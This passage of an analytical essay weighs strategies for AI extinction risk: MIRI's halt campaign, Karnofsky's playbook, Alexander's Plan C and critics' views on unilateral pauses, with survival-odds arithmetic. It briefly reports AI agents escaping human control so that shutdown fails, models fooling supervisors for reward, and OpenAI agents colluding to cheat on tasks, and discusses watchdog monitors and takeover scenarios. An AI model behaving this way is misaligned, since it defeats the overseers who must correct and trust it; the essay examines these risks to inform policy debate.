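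Gioino reports that Soares, when asked, put the probability that humanity won't survive the next ten years above 50%. Soares added that he didn't think this was inevitable and was doing everything he could to stop it. His figure is hard to compare with Yudkowsky's "0%" from 2022 because it combines a forecast about timing with one about the outcome. Someone who gave a 60% chance to superintelligence arriving within ten years, and a 95% chance to extinction if it did, would get 57%. Someone just as sure of extinction who expected slower progress would give a much lower number. So his answer doesn't show whether he has become more hopeful about survival in the long run.

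He also compared his confidence to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, when he would be sure he would lose but not which piece would checkmate him. The comparison applies only if a superintelligence is built, which MIRI wants the halt to prevent. Soares would like nations to treat a rogue superintelligence as at least as serious as nuclear weapons. Asked what he would fund with an unlimited budget, he said he would buy the chip supply chain and refuse to sell anyone more chips.

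In a statement published since the anniversary, which Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on behalf of MIRI, Aaron Scher writes that the policy world has only recently learned of the danger the institute has been warning about for more than two decades. In another newer text, which introduces an official memo, MIRI argues that agents will probably soon be able to support themselves and operate outside human control, so a company or government could no longer count on being able to shut them down. If that is right, officials can rely on shutdown orders only until then. They can order a company to turn off its computers, but an agent that has found its own machines and money would not have to obey.

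By 10 November MIRI had also begun a public campaign. The campaign's website, *Do not accept*, is written like software terms and conditions. Under these terms, visitors have accepted that AIs are already escaping control, that AI companies don't understand how their systems work and keep breaking their safety commitments, and that AI "will very likely kill everyone". MIRI then asks them to add their names to say that they do not accept.

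One argument is that AI companies can't stop because someone else might build advanced AI first. Yudkowsky used it in 2022 to explain why restraint by the careful companies was hopeless. MIRI's site now lists it among the excuses that the public should reject, and cites in reply the nuclear treaties of the Cold War and the small number of firms on which advanced chipmaking depends. The two positions are compatible, since a treaty would bind every company.

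The campaign has critics among people who want it to succeed. rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, pointed out that the film never defines superintelligence or explains why it would threaten everything people love. Most viewers already think human extinction would be bad, so the film's emotional part doesn't persuade them of anything new, and they have to visit the website to find the argument. Caleb Biddulph replied that plenty of people already distrust AI companies and know the idea that AI might kill everyone. Neither had data on how viewers reacted. The criticism points to a change of approach, since Yudkowsky had worried in 2021 that a frightened public would only prompt officials to build AGI first. A frightening film does little to prevent that unless viewers also hear about the treaty.

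### Whether the campaign replaces the 2022 stance

MIRI doesn't present the halt as a way of dying with dignity, and its *2024 Communications Strategy* never uses the word "dignity". But when Bourgon announced the change, he gave most of the reasons found in the 2022 post. He said it would be a mistake to give up, or to pile up optimistic assumptions and act as if they were true. He also said that a breakthrough would probably come from an unexpected direction, and that people who had kept in touch with reality would be in a better position to use it.

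Yudkowsky's views on politics and technology have changed a great deal since 2021. He had little hope then that governments could stop the development of AGI. Now he and his colleagues ask governments to stop it, and they accept the threat of force as part of that. They have also found a use for the delay. These changes don't require a new attitude to terrible odds, because a person who always picks the plan most likely to save humanity should switch when another plan starts to look better.

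The campaign mostly avoids the kind of hopeful assumption that the 2022 post forbids, although a sceptic could say that counting on governments is one. MIRI says openly that success is unlikely, and some of the work would still be useful without a treaty. An off-switch, for example, might let officials respond to a disaster that wasn't fatal. The campaign's weakness is that it takes effort away from technical research. If alignment turns out to be easier than MIRI thinks, MIRI might have lost more by discouraging researchers than it gained by reaching voters.

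The change of audience is more important. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 for people who already shared his despair and needed a reason to keep working. MIRI now addresses politicians and voters, who need to believe that a treaty could work before they will commit anything to it. In *The Problem*, MIRI tells them that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. MIRI could say this and still think governments probably won't act, but a reader could easily come away more hopeful than MIRI is.

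Soares came closest to joining the two in his October interview. He recalled C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay on living with the atomic bomb, which said the bomb should find people playing tennis rather than cowering under desks. "Let it find us lobbying our governments for nuclear nonproliferation treaties," Soares said. Like the 2022 post, he was describing how people ought to behave if the worst happened, but he chose an activity that might help prevent it.

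## Where it agrees and disagrees with harm-reduction plans

People who write harm-reduction plans also want to improve odds they consider bad, and much of their work would earn dignity by Yudkowsky's measure. Hobbhahn's plan depends on secure model weights and human-readable AI reasoning. Yudkowsky had already asked for projects that don't leak, and he preferred a world with Olah's interpretability work to one without it. Pessimists also support small steps. Bensinger, in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, called a voluntary, temporary moratorium an obviously good idea, though he didn't expect it to change humanity's odds much by itself.

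The two camps disagree about how bad the odds are, and therefore about which work can change them. They also disagree about whether a person may help build dangerous AI to make it safer, but that dispute has little to do with the odds.

### Success without dignity

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, answered Yudkowsky in 2023 with an idea he called "success without dignity". He thought humanity had more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the groups working on catastrophic AI risk hardly grew and had no surprising insights. He still didn't want anyone to relax, because he thought humanity was somewhere on the steep part of the logistic curve, where effort raises the odds of survival the most.

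In Karnofsky's scenario, developers first have to build AI about as capable as people that does not try to take over. He thought this might be trivial or fiendishly hard. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing may already have the concept of doing what its supervisor means, and a little training with rewards might be enough to make it act that way. The danger grows when developers reward a model for the results of long tasks without checking the steps, because it can score well by fooling them. Models had received little of this training when he wrote, and he guessed that the situation would get worse. In 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated to cheat on their tasks, which suggests that he was right and makes this part of his scenario less hopeful.

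He thought fairly simple precautions might still work. Developers could train AI "watchdogs" to argue that another system is dangerous, and people could check a random sample of those arguments in depth. Developers could also search for situations that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to behave that way.

Somebody less careful might still build a dangerous system, but Karnofsky hoped that by then trustworthy AIs would greatly outnumber dangerous ones and would do much of the work of stopping them. The trustworthy AIs might find a way to align even very capable systems with little extra effort or expense, demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments acted, or become so good at finding and fixing security holes that people could contain a hostile system.

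He knew the main objections. AI might quickly surpass human ability before the trustworthy systems had time to help. It might be hard to build even human-level AI without giving it ambitious aims of its own. Or a few hostile systems might do irreparable damage while heavily outnumbered. He thought each was less than 50% likely.

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because a person can be nearly certain of doom without being nearly certain of any one of the three. Suppose any one of them would be fatal if right, they are independent, and each has a 40% chance of being right. The chance that all three are wrong is then 0.6³, or about 22%. If each has a 90% chance of being right, that falls to 0.1%. These results depend heavily on the three being independent.

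Karnofsky also relied on his impression that most successful human projects look like "dumpster fires" from close up. His examples included the eradication of smallpox and the fact that nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon since 1945 except in a test. He added that a bed net full of holes may still keep out mosquitoes. Smallpox is a poor comparison for the pessimists' problem, because vaccinators who failed in one village could come back and try again. MIRI thinks the first serious failure with superintelligence may also be the last. Nuclear weapons are a better comparison, but we can't tell from one good outcome how much of it was luck.

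### A playbook instead of a plan

Karnofsky's view of the odds led him to choose work differently. He thought people need a plan when failure is the default and several particular things have to go right. He preferred a *playbook*, a set of measures that each help a little if they go fairly well and a lot if they go very well, even if people neglect the others. His measures were alignment research, safety standards with monitoring, information security, and a careful but competitive AI company.

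He contrasted this with the attitude that humanity is finished without a miracle, so hardly anything matters except buying time and finding brilliant people with unexpected ideas. He suspected that this attitude suits people who dislike reputation management and political compromise, though he said he didn't normally like making such accusations about motives. MIRI's later behaviour is some evidence against his suspicion, since its leaders became more pessimistic and then took up public relations and politics.

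Even on government policy, the two sides were closer than their forecasts suggest. Karnofsky expected voluntary standards to be vague and easy to evade, but thought governments might later copy and strengthen them. In his best case, the United States or other governments would then use sanctions, cyberattacks or harsher measures to enforce the standards abroad or block AI development there. Both sides accept coercion, though MIRI wants a treaty and Karnofsky thought one country might act alone.

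They differ most over the careful AI company. Karnofsky thought such a company could pay for safety research, set an example and, with a lead of several months, use its first human-level systems for a huge amount of automated alignment research. He called this the trickiest item on his list. He wrote that an AI company can do almost unlimited harm, and that its leaders can always argue that they need to move fast today to do good later. He disclosed that his wife was a co-founder and the president of Anthropic. This part of the playbook is an early version of what Scott Alexander now calls Plan C.

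In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated the risk of AI takeover in several scenarios that differed in how much will governments and companies had to address it. His estimates ranged from 7%, with enough will for a serious, coordinated effort, to 75%, with almost nobody trying. That is a difference of 68 percentage points, or about 5.3 bits when measured in log odds.

Someone who believed these numbers could campaign for a halt as hard as MIRI does, because political will makes such a large difference. But even Greenblatt's worst scenario leaves a 25% chance of avoiding takeover, so they would have much more to protect if the campaign failed than someone who thinks takeover is nearly certain.

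### Alexander's case against stopping alone

*Against SURA*, which Alexander published around the beginning of November 2026, is about protecting the fallback. Zvi quotes Alexander's definition of the position he was attacking, which holds that companies that take alignment seriously must stop, even if they expect others to keep racing. It also holds that their employees should quit, whether they work on capabilities or alignment, and even if they think their company is better than its rivals. Under the same position, countries that take the danger seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, whatever they expect China or anyone else to do.

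The demand that employees leave is very broad. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. Under this demand, he would have to leave along with the people who make the model more powerful.

Alexander knows that most supporters of a pause have not meant a unilateral one. In his earlier satirical dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the supporter keeps proposing that America and China pause together, and the opponent keeps objecting that China would race ahead while America paused. In *Against SURA* he argues against people who would accept a unilateral pause.

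Alexander still considers a global pause, Plan A, the best outcome and worth working for. But he thinks it probably won't happen, and that many of the futures in which humanity survives depend on Plan C. A pause needs public alarm, well-informed politicians and technology for checking that nobody cheats, while Plan C needs companies whose leaders and staff care about alignment. If those companies stop, somebody less careful will take the lead, and if those employees quit, their company will have fewer people who want to use its lead for safety. Alexander concludes that people who press only for stopping wreck the fallback to make a pause more likely, and he thinks they also make a pause less likely.

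There is a similar argument about countries. If the United States slowed down without an agreement that other countries would keep, its lead over China would shrink, leaving it less room to pause later, when the systems were more dangerous and a pause might do more good.

Zvi accepts that Plan C accounts for much of humanity's chance of survival, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He doubts that the two plans conflict so sharply. He thinks informing politicians and persuading companies each help both plans, even if not equally. An extreme campaign for stopping could damage Plan C, but he thinks a reasonable one would probably help it. For example, it could worry managers into listening more carefully to employees who might otherwise resign in public.

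He also thinks that quitting a major AI company and raising the alarm obviously gets results. A television interview in September gives him some support. Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. According to So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned, and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed this almost immediately. One resignation had forced the head of a leading AI company to explain himself on television, which is good evidence that quitting raises awareness but much weaker evidence that it makes a pause more likely.

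### One calculation with two answers

The arithmetic is the same as for MIRI's campaign, except that pressure to stop can also damage the fallback. If a is the chance of a global pause, and sA and sC are the chances of survival with and without one, then

survival = a·sA + (1 − a)·sC.

In an invented example, pressure on companies to stop raises the chance of a pause from 10% to 15%, and survival with a pause is 90%. One person thinks the fallback is fairly good and another thinks it is nearly hopeless:

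| | Fairly good fallback | Nearly hopeless fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a pause | falls from 50% to 40% | falls from 2% to 1% |
| Overall survival before | 54% | 10.8% |
| Overall survival after | 47.5% | 14.35% |
| Change in bits | −0.38 | +0.47 |

Both people follow the same rule, which is to choose whatever gives humanity the best chance of survival. But the first should oppose the pressure and the second should support it, because they disagree about whether it gains or loses bits overall. The second person's fallback loses a larger share of its odds, about one bit compared with 0.58 for the first, but this makes little difference because the fallback added so little to humanity's chances to begin with.

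More generally, if the pressure raises the chance of a pause from a to a′ and reduces sC by d, it improves survival only if

(a′ − a)(sA − sC) > (1 − a′)d.

With the same figures for the pause, someone who starts with a 50% fallback should accept the pressure only if it lowers sC by less than about 2.4 percentage points, while someone who starts below 5% should accept it even if it destroys the fallback.

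A person who isn't sure which column is right can average the two, weighting each by how likely they think it is. Pressure lowers the chance of survival by 6.5 points if Plan C is good and raises it by 3.55 points if Plan C is nearly hopeless, so it lowers the overall chance if the good case is more than about 35% likely. On these numbers, even someone who was 60% sure that Plan C was nearly hopeless would do better to protect it.

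The answer also depends on how pressure affects Plan C and the chance of a pause, and nobody has measured either effect. If Zvi is right that moderate pressure does no harm to Plan C, the hopeful person's estimate rises from 54% to 56%, so they should support the pressure too. But if Alexander is right that pressure makes a pause less likely, and its chance falls from 10% to 9%, the pessimist's estimate falls from 10.8% to 9.0%. Pessimists therefore have little reason to worry about damage to Plan C, but good reason to worry about whether their campaign makes governments more likely to act.

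The calculation covers only survival, so it leaves out some people's worry that a pause might last too long. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks this fear is badly out of proportion. She compares people who hold it to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She expects a society that had stopped AI to start again before long if the benefits were so great. On her view, then, leaving the length of the pause out of the calculation would make little difference. MIRI takes the danger of a permanent halt more seriously, but still thinks such a halt would be much better than extinction.

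People can narrow some of these differences by talking. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) wrote statements for each other in private and revised them until both were willing to publish. They convinced each other on many points and ended up much closer in their views. They were only two people who had chosen to cooperate, but their example suggests that some of the disagreement between supporters of aligning AI and supporters of slowing it down comes from arguments that each side hasn't heard.

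### Most of the critics are not near-certain pessimists

Yudkowsky and Soares fit the second column of the table. Alexander does not, because he expects Plan C to succeed often enough to be worth protecting. Most of the people who answered him don't either.

Zvi says he is highly uncertain whether alignment under Plan C is almost hopeless or difficult but very doable. He thinks building superintelligence might end in disaster even if someone solved alignment. He respects the people who consider Plan C doomed but isn't fully convinced by them.

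Geoffrey Irving, another critic, is chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution and has worked at several AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute. He debated Yudkowsky at a conference in August 2026. At the start, Yudkowsky said that neither present human institutions nor anything close to them could align a superintelligence. Irving indicated strong disagreement, according to gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*.

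Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain network, says he has medium confidence in his own argument and thinks anyone more confident than that about where AI is going is "totally crazy". Ben Pace, who also replied, writes of a race to extinction but gives no odds. These critics can't rely on the claim that there is no fallback to lose, so they need another reason to want safety-minded companies to stop, and each offers one.

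### A pause that can end

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues that Alexander chose a weak version of the proposal and admits this late in his post. Irving describes a better version, in which a leading company announces that it has stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. The company keeps its researchers by moving them to alignment and products. If others don't pause in response, it resumes training.

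The company also decides for itself what counts as pausing. This is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors, because the company can base the definition on how its own teams and projects already work. Over time, it can adapt the definition with other companies and governments.

Alexander would rather have companies promise to pause if others do. This seems easier to ask for because a company gives up nothing until its rivals agree. Irving disagrees because, to keep such a promise, a company has to judge from ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions whether they have stopped or would stop. He says companies don't usually act on such evidence. They may find it simpler to stop first and see what happens, though they would still have to judge eventually whether anyone has followed.

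Irving's pause should raise the chance of a global pause less than a permanent stop would, but it should also do much less damage to Plan C. Suppose it raises the chance of a global pause from 10% to 12% and lowers the chance of surviving without one from 50% to 49.5%. Overall survival then rises from 54% to about 54.4%. If the chance of surviving without a global pause fell to 49% instead, overall survival would drop just below 54%. A short pause can therefore appeal to someone who is fairly optimistic about Plan C, but the company has to be able to afford it.

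In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic is already carrying out something like Plan C. On this account, the company is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It will then pause to use its lead for alignment research, let AI finish improving itself, and gamble on a *pivotal act*, a decisive step that would stop others from causing a catastrophe. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month.

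Hobbhahn suggested that an AI company might get a hundred years of human research out of less than one year. At that rate, a one-month lead would yield a little over eight years of research, which could be enough if alignment needs steady work but far too little if it needs several generations. A lead that short would also disappear during almost any pause of the kind Irving wants. But the company would then be giving up only a weak fallback, so a short lead also makes Plan C harder to defend. CA23 credits the strategy with some benefits that don't depend on the lead, including influence over policy and probably better safety practices at rival companies.

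### Whether anyone may build it

Vitalik objects to Plan C on moral grounds. According to *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), the plan would end with the companies that care about alignment agreeing among themselves to pause when their systems are about to become dangerously superintelligent. They would make one AI as safe as possible and release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

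Vitalik compares Alexander's Plan C with a message from an American technology entrepreneur that is openly domineering and nationalistic. Alexander's tone is much wiser, but Vitalik thinks the two plans amount to the same thing in practice. Both Alexander and the entrepreneur argue that AI is dangerous and that their side should build it first because they are the good guys. This comparison is a little unfair, since only Alexander's plan includes a coordinated pause. But the pause comes at the end, and nobody can check beforehand whether the companies will go through with it. Until then, a company following Plan C would act much like one that simply wants to win.

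Vitalik applies a moral test he learned partly from Alexander's own essays of the 2010s, that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. In one of those essays, Alexander recommended arguing with evidence and logic because they work better for people who are right, while violence works equally well for everyone. Racing is more like violence in this respect, because any company that believes in its own goodness can use the same argument to justify it. If three companies each race because they think they are the safest, at least two of them are wrong.

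In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes how employees who think their company is better for the world than its rivals can find it easier to justify compromises on safety, because they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and quit about three months before writing the letter. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to think that pushing ahead was desirable. This is one former employee's account, and some of the history may be from before Zarkesh arrived. But it gives a reason to trust the last step of Plan C less, because the people who have to pause will have spent years explaining why their company must not fall behind.

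Doubt about that step also lowers the value of the fallback. Suppose survival is 50% if the companies pause as promised and 10% if they don't, and the two are equally likely. Then sC is 30%, and pressure to stop is worthwhile if the resulting loss is less than about 3.5 percentage points, rather than 2.4.

Karnofsky had considered a version of Vitalik's argument in 2023. He granted that helping an AI company is in one sense "being part of the problem", since a world where many people do it seems worse than one where few do. But he thought most people building AI didn't believe in the danger or didn't care about it, so they would carry on whatever the worried minority decided. That premise is weaker now, because by autumn 2026 AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees had called for a possible slowdown, so more of the people building AI might respond if others held back.

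Zvi makes a stronger moral claim. He says he isn't a deontologist (someone who believes some acts are wrong in themselves, even when they would lead to better results), but that building something that might kill everyone does seem evil by that standard. If he is right, a company can't justify building it by showing that a rival would do it worse.

Somebody has to set a limit on how much risk is allowed, because prohibiting every risk would rule out almost any new technology. Even people with very different forecasts could agree that AI companies have crossed a low limit. If nobody may knowingly impose more than a 1% chance of catastrophe on everyone, Hinton's 10% and Leike's lowest figure are both ten times too high. Greenblatt's 7% chance of a takeover also exceeds the limit, and he gave that estimate for the scenario in which governments and companies try hardest. A 1% limit would therefore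 forbid much more than Plan C.

Safety-minded researchers at AI companies face nearly the same choice as George, an unemployed chemist in a 1973 example by Bernard Williams. George opposes chemical and biological weapons but can have a job in a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would do the work with more enthusiasm. Someone who looks only at results will tell George to take it. Williams thought this overlooks the fact that George is connected to his own actions differently than to someone else's. Unlike George's work, the researchers' work would be likely to kill them and everyone they hope to protect.

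Yudkowsky's 2008 warning about self-deception also gives a practical reason for a flat rule. A company that stands to earn billions by building AI safely has an unusually strong motive to believe it can. People who judge acts by their consequences can accept this argument.

Soares is much surer of doom than Zvi, but more cautious on this question. He asks whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if the builders think they can do it more safely than their competitors, and says he has no confident answer. He is confident that anyone who takes on this responsibility also has a greater duty to do everything they can to change the circumstances that seem to require it. By that standard, a company could follow Plan C only if it also did everything it could to bring about Plan A.

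A person's view of the odds of survival doesn't settle their view of the ethics of building AI. Someone can think survival very unlikely and still be unsure whether building AI is always wrong, or think alignment may well succeed and still refuse to take part. Even a person who accepts that engineers must not build dangerous AI has to think about consequences when choosing how to campaign, because pressing the most careful company to stop could make catastrophe more or less likely.

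### Lesser evils and second militias

Alexander replied to Vitalik a few days later, in a passage that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Alexander accepted that the companies that take alignment most seriously might fail to arrange a pause among themselves. But he did not think that people who try their hardest to strike a bargain and fail should then press the better side to surrender.

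He gives several comparisons. He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils in American politics and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out and let the Republicans win. He thinks war is evil but wouldn't tell good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He would welcome a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons but doesn't think a country should give up its own while its enemies keep theirs. He hates Twitter but stays on it so as not to leave it to bad people.

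These comparisons show that unilateral restraint is not always admirable. In most of them, though, the better side can take part without endangering everyone, and the main danger is that the worse side wins. A Democratic victory, for example, would not carry a substantial risk of killing both parties' voters. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, but a country keeps them partly to deter an attack, and one company's superintelligence would not deter a rival's from going wrong. Alexander's argument requires the careful company's AI to be considerably safer than the one that would otherwise come first.

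Pace offers comparisons in which the better side creates the same danger. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the government of Mexico, so a group of citizens builds a militia to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. In another, a country races to build enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction because a rival is secretly doing so. In a third, people fight a lethally addictive social network by building another that is just as lethal, and promise to fix it once everyone has joined. In the last, which is hardly an analogy, a company that works on AI safety switches to building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety than the competition, and an employee has to decide whether to stay.

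In the first two cases, Pace asks the reader to imagine being a government that has foiled one group and must decide whether to reward or punish the other. Most people would punish it. But that government can stop both groups, as the world could under Plan A, while Alexander asks what to do if nobody can stop them.

If the Mexican government could stop neither the cartels nor the militia, a citizen might reasonably consider helping the militia. That would be a bad choice if the fighting was likely to destroy the country whoever won, or if the militia was unlikely to give up power afterwards. Alexander has to persuade people that neither problem applies to the companies he wants to keep in the race. People who think failure is near-certain expect the race to end in disaster whoever wins, and Vitalik doubts that the companies would give up power.

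## Whether it escapes the normalization objection

A published plan can change humanity's odds even if no company follows it, because readers may become more or less willing to accept the danger. The pessimists raise this worry about harm-reduction plans, but it also applies to their own writing.

### The steps of the argument

The normalization objection has four premises:

- The plan leaves a risk of catastrophe that nobody should impose on the world.
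- By presenting it as a plan, its author signals that this risk is tolerable.
- People who pick up that signal put up less resistance to building the technology.
- The lost resistance costs humanity more safety than the plan's precautions add.

If all four are true, the plan raises the total risk. But someone can agree that a plan weakens resistance and still think it does more good than harm.

Suppose a halt is 10% likely and would give humanity a 90% chance of survival. Suppose also that a good plan would raise the chance of survival without a halt from 40% to 50%. Without the plan, the overall chance of survival is 45%. Even if publishing the plan made a halt impossible, the overall chance would be 50%, so the plan would still be worth publishing.

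A pessimist might think that a halt is 2% likely and would give humanity a 50% chance of survival, and that the plan would raise the chance of survival without a halt from 0.5% to 1%. If publishing the plan lowers the chance of a halt from 2% to 1%, the overall chance of survival stays at 1.49%. If publishing it lowers the chance of a halt any further, the plan is harmful overall, even though it doubles the chance of survival without a halt. The objection is therefore most serious for plans that add only a little safety, and pessimists think nearly all plans are of this kind.

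### A risk nobody should impose

The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) carefully defends the moral part of the argument in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. The AI might do far more good than saving five minutes, but it puts billions of lives at stake instead of four. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the AI's risk, and the driver, unlike Altman, asked permission. Häggström thinks these differences together oblige Altman to be more careful than the driver.

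Häggström doesn't demand zero risk. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 deaths on average, and he takes that very seriously. But he won't call such a risk unacceptable on that basis alone, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that people each name their "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction they would accept from continued AI development. He puts his own at 2%, partly because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give his own number, but says present risks are far above it, well into double-digit percentages. He thinks it is up to developers to show otherwise before they release anything.

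He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than survival after 35 releases. This matters for plans like Hobbhahn's, in which a company uses each AI to make the next one trustworthy. Ten such steps with a 5% risk each would carry a 40% chance of catastrophe overall.

Häggström thinks the medical rule on consent is too strict, since it would give every person on Earth a veto over any large project. He wants democratic consent instead, from voters who understand the danger and have heard candidates argue about it, but no country has held such an election.

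Häggström's case is persuasive if the risk really is that high, and Dario Amodei's own estimate in 2023 was between 10% and 25%. But he is judging companies that build AI. Someone who writes a plan for those companies imposes no risk directly, and Häggström never argues that plans make the risk look normal.

### Frameworks without a limit

AI companies publish *safety frameworks*, documents that explain how they will test their models and what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* examines the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. MIRI published the paper, but it represents only the views of its writers, Collman, Rogero and Brewer. OpenAI's framework was from December 2023, and the other four were from early 2025.

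They found no figure in any of them for how much risk the company would accept after all its precautions, and no procedure for estimating that risk. They point out that NASA often publishes both its estimate of the chance of a disaster and the level of risk at which it would stop.

A typical framework lists dangers the company can foresee, sets a test for each, and prescribes precautions for any model that reaches a threshold. Collman and colleagues object that a test shows only the least a model can do, because the testers may fail to bring out an ability or the model may hide it. To show how companies gloss over this, they insert the missing words into the companies' sentences. For example, where Google DeepMind refers to models that pose risks of severe harm, they add "we assess to" before "pose". They also note that Anthropic promised a compelling case that it had overlooked no substantial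 threat, yet left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because nobody understood it well enough. In their view, companies "smuggle in, or outright assert" the claim that any danger a framework leaves out is small enough to ignore.

OpenAI did set a limit in words. It allowed itself to keep developing a model that it still rated "high" risk after precautions. A "high" rating included models that could help anyone with basic training in a relevant field create a biological or nuclear threat. Collman and colleagues think this is better than stating no limit, but they consider it far too permissive.

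This is good evidence that companies have made the risk look better understood than it is. The names they give their policies can also have this effect. In *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* (2023), Simeon Campos argued that "responsible scaling" was a misleading label if nobody could rule out a 1% risk of extinction, and that "catastrophic scaling" might be more apt.

MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* criticizes OpenAI for treating scientific uncertainty as a reason to keep building and learn along the way. It compares this with older industries, quoting a 1954 tobacco advertisement and a 1997 oil company advertisement that both used gaps in the science to play down harm. The comparison works better against OpenAI than against Hobbhahn, who doesn't play down the danger.

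Collman and colleagues also predict that if the companies gave an honest, sound estimate of the total risk, it would put off investors and make policymakers ask whether these companies should exist at all. If they are right, vague frameworks do shield companies from resistance. Amodei's estimate is some evidence against the prediction, since Anthropic went on raising money after he gave it, though a number mentioned in an interview may have less effect than an official estimate with the reasoning attached.

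### Whether the signal weakens resistance

Michael Dickens gives the fullest version of the objection in *Alignment Bootstrapping Is Dangerous* (2025). *Alignment bootstrapping* means using slightly superhuman AI to work out how to align much more capable AI. Dickens compares the companies' confidence in it to that of a space agency that builds wooden rockets and reports good progress because it has switched from maple to oak.

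Dickens can imagine a more respectable position. A company could admit that its plan has an unacceptably high risk of killing everyone, say that it would much prefer a global halt, and explain that it is continuing only because its rivals would do worse. He would still think the company was wrong, but he would understand it. He complains that no company's published plan says this, so the wider world doesn't take the danger seriously, coordination becomes harder, and careful developers feel forced to follow the dangerous plan. He calls this "a self-fulfilling prophecy".

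So he objects to the missing warning as well as the plan. In *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?*, he lists Hobbhahn's plan among those that depend on bootstrapping, and grants that some of these plans include the caveat that bootstrapping could fail.

Leahy and Gabe reported something similar in 2023 from their experience trying to persuade people that AGI development should stop. They wrote that many people in AI safety privately agreed but endorsed responsible scaling policies much more loudly. They called this public lying and said it was one of the biggest direct obstacles they had met. They were well placed to notice it, but struggling campaigners also have a motive to blame their allies. Leahy and Gabe's experience also can't show how many officials would have listened if those allies had been blunter.

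Gabe (Gabriel Alfour) later had more success. According to *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026), the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year, and 112 supported its campaign on extinction risk, superintelligence and binding regulation. Companies had been publishing safety frameworks throughout that time, so the frameworks had not made the danger seem normal to these lawmakers. However, the figures come from a campaigner, and lawmakers who accept a briefing may already be worried. Supporting a campaign is also much easier than passing a law.

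Häggström cites polls from 2023 and 2025 as signs that a silent majority, at least in the West, favors slowing the race to superintelligence. If he is right, most people are already convinced that the risk is intolerable and need a way to act on it. Published plans might then do little harm to public opinion but still influence officials, who are more likely to read them and may be looking for a reason to wait.

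A written warning may also not be enough. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares reports that people take the danger more seriously when he treats it as obvious than when he seems ashamed of raising it. This is one person's impression, but if listeners judge a danger by how the speaker behaves, they will also notice what a company does after it issues a warning. OpenAI said in its technical report on GPT-4 that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources, and that more research was needed, but it released the model anyway. If a company printed Dickens's statement and then kept to its schedule, people might learn that serious organizations take even "unacceptable" risks.

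An experiment could test much of this directly. Researchers could give one group of readers a plan, a second group the same plan with Dickens's warning, and a third group no plan, then ask them all whether they would support a halt. Dickens cites no such comparison, and the British figures can't replace it because they come from one campaign with one message and no comparison group.

### Less than a fifty percent chance

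Some of the pessimists' own sentences look more open to this objection than anything in Hobbhahn's plan. In the April 2022 post, Yudkowsky says humanity would die with even more dignity if developers tried a hopeless alignment scheme whose chance of success looked more like 0.1% than zero. A company could read this as faint praise for building something that was 99.9% likely to kill everyone. A company could also misuse the unit of dignity. If it raised the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2%, it could announce a gain of a full bit and leave out the 99.8% chance of extinction.

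Two months later, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. In it he writes "I'll take it" of a powerful AGI that could carry out a "pivotal superhuman engineering task", and so stop anyone else from destroying the world, if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. At just under 50%, the expected number of deaths would be at least about half a billion.

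He wrote this to explain what he means when he calls alignment lethally difficult. Some readers thought he was asking for mathematical proof, or for an AI that shared human values exactly. He answers that he would settle for any significant chance that somebody survives, and that nobody is on course to achieve even that. He calls smaller risks "a nice luxury". He thinks developers who could make death less than certain could probably get the risk under 5% with only slightly more effort, so he wasn't recommending a 50% risk when a smaller one was available.

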